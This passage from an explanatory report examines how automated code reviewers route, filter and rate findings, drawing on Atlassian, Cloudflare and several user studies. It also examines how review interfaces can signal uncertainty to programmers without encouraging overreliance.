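The two suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but unlike in the DeepMind experiment, people did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong; the suggestions mainly failed to help them catch its mistakes.

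The researchers also tried having the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass on those it was unsure about. This helped with some factual and long-document questions but failed on all 17 deception questions. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI created subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the speaker was being deceptive. A code review tool could make the same mistake if it asks a programmer to confirm details of a finding but not whether the change is safe.

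### Why routed cases are the hardest to help with

Routing by confidence leaves programmers with the findings on which the AI is least reliable. Suppose an AI reviewer judges 1,000 findings, 800 with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. It is right on 95% of the first group and 55% of the second, so its overall accuracy is 87%. If the tool settles the 800 automatically, the programmer sees only the 200, where 45% of the AI's verdicts are wrong. A programmer who has heard that the tool is 87% accurate will trust these verdicts far too much. A team that uses routing should measure accuracy on the routed findings separately and give programmers that figure.

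The explanations can make this worse. In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers took the runs that agreed with the majority verdict and showed people the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. When the majority verdict was wrong, people therefore saw an especially appealing case for a wrong answer. Search results and quotes did no measurable harm, probably because they can still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

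Together, the two studies suggest that routing works when people have an advantage over the AI. Programmers who know the code may well have one, but neither study measures how large it is, because the participants were not experts in the subjects they judged.

### Atlassian's filter for review comments

Makers of automated reviewers have a good reason to filter findings. Lin, Liang and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had responded to. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. These figures exclude comments that got no response, so the shares may differ for all CodeRabbit comments.

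Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, filters its automated reviewer's comments twice. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one language model writes the comments and another rejects those that don't fit the change under review. A smaller model then predicts whether each remaining comment will lead to a code change. Atlassian says this model scores each comment from 0 to 1, and that the company chose the cut-off by testing different values on live users.

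The company trained the smaller model on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labeled with whether the author later changed the line it referred to. The model receives only the comment, not the code, so it can't check whether a finding is true. It learns what kinds of comments developers tend to act on.

How often developers act on a comment is a different quantity from the p × L in the threshold rule. Suppose developers act on 80% of comments about confusing variable names but only 15% of those about possible race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of two operations. A cut-off of 30% would keep the naming comments and hide the race-condition ones. But if 15% of the race-condition comments are right and each such bug would otherwise take up 40 hours of developers' time, checking one comment takes 10 minutes and saves six hours on average.

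Atlassian's automated reviewer did well by the company's own measure, which is how often a comment is followed by a change to the line. Over a year in more than 1,900 Atlassian repositories, it posted over 54,000 comments, and 38.7% were followed by a change, compared with 44.5% of human comments. The measure counts a change even if the developer made it for another reason. The figures are also self-reported, and most of the paper's authors work at Atlassian.

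Giving the model better information may also raise the share of comments that developers act on. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes a March 2026 test on customers' pull requests. The standard version averaged 2.28 comments per run, and developers acted on 31.9% of them. When the model also saw the code and discussion from a similar past pull request, it averaged 2.11 comments, and developers acted on 41.9%. Only some pull requests have a similar predecessor, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a team should try improving the model's information before hiding more of its findings.

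### Cloudflare's coordinator

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses severity ratings to decide whether code can be merged. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes its system, which has up to seven specialised reviewers, covering areas such as security and performance, and a coordinator that judges their findings. The reviewers rate each finding as critical (it will cause an outage or an attacker can exploit it), warning (a measurable regression or concrete risk) or suggestion. The coordinator merges duplicates, drops findings it considers speculative, trivial or false, and reads the source code when it is unsure.

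The coordinator then follows fixed rules. It approves a change that has only suggestions, or some warnings that pose no risk to the live system. It withdraws any earlier approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and it blocks the merge if there is even one critical finding. A human reviewer can override its decision by commenting "break glass".

Anthropic's check never blocks a merge by itself, but it outputs the number of findings at each severity level so that a team can write its own rule for when to block one.

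Blocking a merge is useful only if the developer would otherwise have ignored a real finding. Suppose developers ignore 20% of real critical findings, each of which would cost 40 hours, and a wrongful block costs one hour. Compared with just showing the finding, blocking is worthwhile when

p × 0.2 × 40 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true whenever p is above 11%. But if the model inflates severity and the defect would really take up only two hours, p has to be above 71%. Severity inflation is therefore a bigger problem in a system that blocks merges than in one that only displays labels.

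Cloudflare reports 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in the 30 days to 9 April 2026. Its system averaged about 1.2 findings per review, a number the company says it deliberately kept low. About 5% of the findings in its published breakdown were critical, but the breakdown adds up to 145,207 findings and the text gives a total of 159,103.

People used the override on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. Cloudflare says it is proudest of this figure, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy. Developers can also dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix". All of these figures are self-reported, and Cloudflare doesn't say what share of the findings were real or how many defects the coordinator dropped.

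### What hiding findings costs

A filter usually raises precision but lowers recall, the share of real defects that the tool reports. Atlassian says its earlier filters, which used simple rules, had this effect. Suppose a reviewer produces 100 findings, 40 of them real, and a filter keeps 50, of which 32 are real. Precision rises from 40% to 64%, but the filter hides eight real defects. If each finding takes ten minutes to check, the filter also saves 500 minutes, so it saves time overall only if the hidden defects would take up less than 62.5 minutes each on average. A single hidden bug that took up 40 hours would use almost five times the time saved.

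The usual statistics don't show when a filter hides a useful finding, because a hidden finding can't lead to a code change or a complaint. The missing feedback also affects later versions of a filter like Atlassian's, which learns from what developers did with posted comments. If an early version wrongly hides most comments about race conditions, the next version will have few examples showing that they are useful.

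A team can correct for this by showing programmers a random sample of the findings that the filter would have hidden. Suppose a filter hides 2,000 findings, and programmers check 100 of them at random. If four are real, the filter has probably hidden about 80 real defects, although with a sample this small the true number could be from about 20 to 200. At 10 minutes each, the checks would take about 17 hours. The team could reduce this time by sampling potentially severe findings at a higher rate and weighting the results to account for the uneven sampling.

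Cut-offs also go out of date. When Atlassian extended its reviewer from a few repositories to all of them, the share of comments that led to changes fell from about 40% to 33%. The share recovered after Atlassian retrained the filter on about 53,000 comments instead of 10,000. But when Atlassian replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that writes the comments, the share stayed about the same without retraining.

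The filter probably kept working after that switch because it calculates its own score from the text. A cut-off on stated confidence would be more fragile. Suppose the same real findings typically had a stated confidence of 90% with the old model and 70% with its better-calibrated replacement. A cut-off of 80% would hide most of them, even though the new model is no worse at finding bugs. Precision among the remaining findings might rise, so the team could mistake the change for an improvement.

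Some systems switch models automatically. Cloudflare's can switch its coordinator to an older model when the usual one is overloaded, and it uses a cheaper model from the start for very small code changes. Different models may draw the line between "warning" and "critical" in different places, so whether a finding blocks a merge could depend on which model is running. Cloudflare could measure how often this happens by running each model on the same past findings and comparing which ones they rate critical.

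## How can a review interface signal uncertainty?

Suppose an automated reviewer suspects that any customer of an online shop can download other customers' invoices by changing the number in the web address. The function that fetches an invoice doesn't check who owns it. But the reviewer hasn't seen the code that handles the request earlier on, and that code may do the check. The interface could express this doubt in at least seven ways:

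| Form | How it might look here | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "70% likely to be real" | Calibrated confidence |
| Word | "This might expose invoices" | Hedges that appear mainly on doubtful findings |
| Defined level | "Medium: one step is unverified" | An honest account of what it checked |
| Highlighting | Shading on the code in doubt | A separate score for each piece of code |
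| Unchecked assumptions | "Assumes that no earlier code checks ownership" | Awareness of what it hasn't checked |
| Explicit "unknown" | "Can't tell whether earlier code checks ownership" | Readiness to withhold a verdict |
| Evidence | The relevant lines and a test result | Access to the code, and ideally the ability to run it |

### Percentages, words and levels

A percentage is compact, and a program can sort or filter by it. But it doesn't include the reason for the doubt, so a programmer who sees 70% still has to work out what might be wrong. People also misread percentages. In the dot experiment, newcomers took high ones almost literally but trusted the AI too much when the percentage was low.

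*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared percentages with written explanations. In one experiment, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Each row of the table describes a group of 20 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
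|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only people who saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone, and even they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

Explanations did not help with visual puzzles. In an experiment with 100 people, those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who saw its explanations. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and no added information was clearly better than showing the answer alone. In a smaller experiment with similar puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The results may differ from those for the logic questions because readers can check a written argument against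 a written question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. If so, code review should be closer to the logic questions, because a programmer can compare a comment with the code.

A hedging word fits naturally into a comment, but a reader could take "might" to mean 20% or 70%. It can also blur the distinction between likelihood and harm. For example, "An attacker might read invoices" could describe a bug that may not exist or a real bug that attackers may never exploit.

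Whether a hedge is in the first person may also matter. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When the AI hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

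A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is informative only if the model uses it selectively. Suppose a reviewer hedges 50 of its 100 findings, and 15 of those are real, compared with 35 of the other 50. A hedged finding then has a 30% chance of being real, and an unhedged one has a 70% chance. If the reviewer hedges every finding, programmers can't use the phrase to tell which findings are more likely to be real, and they will probably learn to skip it.

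When a confidence level has a written definition, the programmer can see from the label what kind of evidence supports a finding. Under PROBE's rubric, the invoice finding is Medium because one step depends on an assumption that the agent couldn't verify. A program can partly check that label by logging which files the agent opened and which tests it ran.

Having only a few levels also makes it easier to measure how often the findings at each level are real. If a team checks 300 findings spread evenly over three levels, it can estimate that share for each level to within about 10 percentage points. With ten levels, the margin of error would be about 18 points. The team could print the measured share next to each label, such as "Medium: 45% of these findings were real".

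### Highlighting doubtful code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting helps programmers find mistakes in AI-written code. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, with ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

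To find the likely edits, the researchers first had six other programmers correct each program, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed. They set the cut-offs so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

One program converted numbers to base 7 but wrongly added a zero to every result. The likely-edit method highlighted only that zero, while the low-probability method highlighted correct words such as "if", "else" and "return". In code, as in prose comments, a low probability may mean only that the model had several good options, such as names for a new variable.

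| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per program (mean) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed (mean) | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added (mean) | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | Not applicable | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People were significantly faster with likely-edit highlights than with low-probability ones. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference narrowly missed significance. The differences in tests passed were not significant. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, since 44% of attempts ran out of time with likely-edit highlights, compared with 70% with low-probability highlights and 70% with none.

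The highlights also changed what people edited. Programmers changed 65% of the likely-edit tokens when they were highlighted and 47% of the same tokens when they weren't. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. One participant called the low-probability highlights "noise, so I completely ignored it".

This is close to a best case for highlighting, because the likely-edit method used corrections to the same programs that participants were working on. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code. Even good highlights could make people stop too early. Deleting the extra zero made the base-7 program pass every test but left a bug in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted code with that bug, a similar share to the other conditions. These three finished sooner, but they are too few to show overreliance.

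In interviews, participants preferred shading to exact probabilities. Most disliked a single score for the whole program because it didn't help them find the error. They also wanted to know why the tool had highlighted something.

Later work has focused on improving the highlights. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) aims to give calibrated estimates of which parts of generated code need repair, but it relies on the 2023 experiment for evidence that developers benefit. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) argues that a warning about a whole response leaves developers to check all of it, whereas a warning about particular lines could help them debug.

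Automated reviewers usually already attach each finding to a line of code. Highlighting the code that the uncertainty depends on would be more useful. For the invoice finding, this is the earlier request-handling code, which may not be in the pull request, so the interface would need to link to it.

### Explanations in AI code review

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on actual pull requests. The 34 participants, recruited online, all knew Python, and about half were professional developers. Each person accepted or rejected nine small changes to an open-source collection of algorithms.

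GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw three changes with only this recommendation and three with review comments as well, which averaged 320 words per change. For the remaining three, they also saw highlights on the code the comments referred to, and could hover over a highlight to read a detailed explanation. The order of these conditions varied.

| | Recommendation only | With review comments | With comments and full explanations |
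|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | 66.67% | 89.22% | 77.45% |
| Time per change (mean) | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Gao and colleagues found that participants trusted the AI most when they saw full explanations, but agreed with it most when they saw only the review comments. They suggest that more detail gives people more to object to. Every written response that disagreed with the AI's reasoning, or was unsure about it, came from the full-explanation condition. One participant noticed that the argument seemed to contradict the recommendation, and decided against the AI.

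The contrast between comments and full explanations is tentative, though. After correction for multiple comparisons, full explanations significantly increased trust and comments significantly increased agreement, both compared with the recommendation alone, but comments and full explanations did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. A programming error also paired some changes with some conditions more often than intended, so the changes themselves may have caused part of the differences. Time did not differ significantly.

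A person can agree with a wrong recommendation, so agreement doesn't show that a decision was correct. In this study, the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had done with the change, so the 89.22% agreement rate is also the share of decisions that matched the project's. Someone who followed the AI without reading any code would have scored 100%. The AI made no mistakes by this standard, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch them. The standard is also imperfect, since a project can reject correct code for reasons such as not needing it.

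Lower agreement could even be better if the AI were sometimes wrong. Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong, and people who see only comments follow 89.22% of recommendations, right or wrong. They would make the correct decision 73.5% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8922 + 0.2 × 0.1078 = 0.735

People given full explanations, who followed 77.45% of the right recommendations, would do better than this if they followed fewer than about 42% of the wrong ones. Nobody knows whether they would, because Gao and colleagues left this test for future work.

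Higher trust isn't clearly good either. One statement on the questionnaire was that the participant could count on the system "to be correct all the time". Someone who strongly agrees with that about any current automated reviewer trusts it too much. The study also showed participants no confidence ratings, so it doesn't show how explanations and ratings work together.

### Evidence for vulnerability ratings

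Unlike an explanation, evidence can be checked against something other than the AI's word. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents EAVA, a system that rates vulnerabilities with CVSS and shows its support for each rating. It reads a bug report, including screenshots and code, and adds information about the affected project. For each of the eight CVSS metrics, it then lists clues from the report, explains how they lead to its answer, and retrieves similar past vulnerabilities.

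Writing out this reasoning also made the ratings more accurate. EAVA scored 0.67 for severity bands on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, while a version trained to answer without reasoning scored 0.57. EAVA costs about 3 cents per report to run, mostly for finding similar vulnerabilities.

Eight security practitioners, each with three to five years of experience, then used EAVA on 40 vulnerabilities, giving 320 metric ratings. They saw the original report, the CVSS definitions, EAVA's answer and its evidence, and chose their own answer. EAVA was right on 284 of the ratings, and participants found the evidence useful for 275 of those.

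The 36 ratings that EAVA got wrong matter more for judging overreliance. The practitioners chose the correct answer in 12 of them and a wrong one in 24. Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people are unlikely to be misled, because in 18 of the 24, either the public information wasn't enough to determine the answer or the NVD's own rating may have been wrong. In one of these cases, the NVD rated a flaw's impact on availability as High, although the report mentioned no such impact and EAVA answered None.

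If those 18 cases are left out, the practitioners corrected 12 of EAVA's 18 remaining mistakes. That is encouraging, but the researchers excluded only cases where people had failed to give the reference answer, which makes the result look better. The study also had no group that worked without the evidence, so we can't tell how much the evidence helped.

When EAVA's answer was wrong, participants still rated its evidence as highly factual, but the evidence was less relevant and less complete. For example, a reviewer could correctly quote the line that fetches an invoice and still miss the check that makes the code safe. A programmer therefore needs to ask both whether the evidence is true and whether it is enough to prove the finding.

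### What programmers asked for

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with the software toolmaker JetBrains to study how people review changes that an AI agent has made across several files. They asked programmers to help design a review interface. Here the AI writes the code instead of reviewing it, but the programmer faces a similar problem because the AI presents doubtful and safe parts of its work with the same confidence.

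Seventeen practitioners, mostly experienced software engineers and AI researchers, took part in the first workshop. They put their difficulties into four groups and voted on how serious each was. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous", and lack of control received the other five. Seven participants returned for a second workshop, where they sketched solutions and arranged them into three levels:

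- **The whole change:** diagrams of the architecture and the flow of data, a guided tour of the AI's reasoning, and a view of how many tokens the AI spent on each part, which might reveal neglected areas.
- **Each file:** a risk score for the file and its lines, traffic lights from a second AI called the Judge, and a "security cage" that limits what the agent can do.
- **Each piece of code:** the smallest groups of edits that work together, with links to the relevant parts of the original request and the AI's reasoning.

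Few of these signals are confidence ratings in the strict sense. The risk score is higher for code that has rarely changed, which may be a better guide to how much harm a mistake would do than to how likely a mistake is. A red light from the Judge combines harm and likelihood, as a single priority label does. The Judge is a language model, and the researchers say the interface should make clear that its verdicts are only probable.

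The researchers built a clickable prototype with AI assessments written in advance and showed survey respondents an animated demonstration. After discarding 54 responses that appeared to come from language models, they had 43 left. Respondents rated the three levels 3.50, 3.69 and 3.91 out of 5 on average, with the pieces of code rated highest. Many wanted traffic lights on those pieces to show the AI's confidence. Of the respondents, 67% thought the tool would help them judge whether a change was trustworthy, and 52% thought this would take less effort than with their current tools.

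These are expectations, since respondents hadn't used the prototype in a review. Some of them (35%) had also taken part in earlier workshops. The researchers didn't test whether the signals were accurate, helped people find more bugs, or saved time.

### Unchecked assumptions and explicit unknowns

One complaint from the workshops was that AI agents don't reveal the assumptions behind their code. An automated reviewer could list the assumptions behind each finding. The invoice finding assumes only that no earlier code checks who owns the invoice. Stating this assumption turns a vague doubt into a question that someone who knows the project might answer in seconds.

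A model that overlooks a safeguard may not notice that it is assuming there isn't one. Logs can help, because a program can use them to find when a finding depends on a function in a file the agent never opened, and add that function to the list of assumptions. The list should include only assumptions that would change the verdict if false, because every finding also rests on dozens of trivial ones.

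An explicit "unknown" is useful when the reviewer lacks the information to judge a finding. A confidence of 50% could mean that half of similar findings turned out to be real, or that the reviewer had no basis for an estimate. In the first case, the programmer might investigate the finding. In the second, it may be quicker to give the reviewer the missing file and rerun the review.

Severity can be unknown too. If the reviewer can't determine whether the invoices contain bank details, it could report that instead of assuming the worst, which the models in the bounty study tended to do. EAVA and the practitioners had to choose a value for every metric, even when the public information wasn't enough to determine it. An "unknown" option would have shown which of their disagreements were due to missing facts.

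A model could also overuse "unknown" instead of making difficult judgements. A team can check for this by counting how often programmers resolve an "unknown" using files the model could have opened.

### One finding written in two ways

A tool could report the invoice finding like this:

> **High, 95%.** Customers can download other customers' invoices.

Or it could report it like this:

A review interface can rate severity and confidence separately, and show both the evidence for a finding and what remains unchecked. For example, it might report, with high severity and medium confidence, that a logged-in customer may be able to download another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. Medium confidence here means that the finding is plausible, but at least one step is unverified. The evidence is that line 84 of `billing.py` looks up the invoice by number without checking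 its owner, and that a test that called this function as customer A returned customer B's invoice. The unchecked step is whether earlier code blocks the request. Logging in as customer A and requesting customer B's invoice through the website would show whether it does.

The 95% confidence in the first version is hard to justify, because the reviewer hasn't seen code that could make the finding false. The test in the second version doesn't show whether the finding is true either, because it calls the function directly and skips the code that runs before it.

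Showing the evidence has the most experimental support. In the fact-checking experiment, search results and quotes initially helped people, but adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts led many to accept its mistakes. The second version also shows a verdict with its evidence, so it could cause the same problem. The results on the logic questions are more hopeful, because people saw the AI's answer with its explanation and corrected more of its mistakes.

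The highlighting experiment gives some support for pointing to a specific line, if that line needs attention. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that expressing doubt in words can reduce overreliance, but they tested first-person hedges, not "may be able to" or a defined level. The preference for shading over exact probabilities is a reason to try coarse levels, but it doesn't show that coarse levels improve people's decisions. The case for listing the unchecked assumption rests on programmers' complaints and on the argument that it tells them what to check. None of the experiments described here tested the effect of listing the assumption separately from other features.

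The second version is also several times as long, which matters when a pull request has ten findings. An interface could show the severity, confidence and unchecked assumption first and let the programmer click to see the evidence. That would save reading time, but programmers who don't click would miss the evidence, which is the part with the best experimental support.
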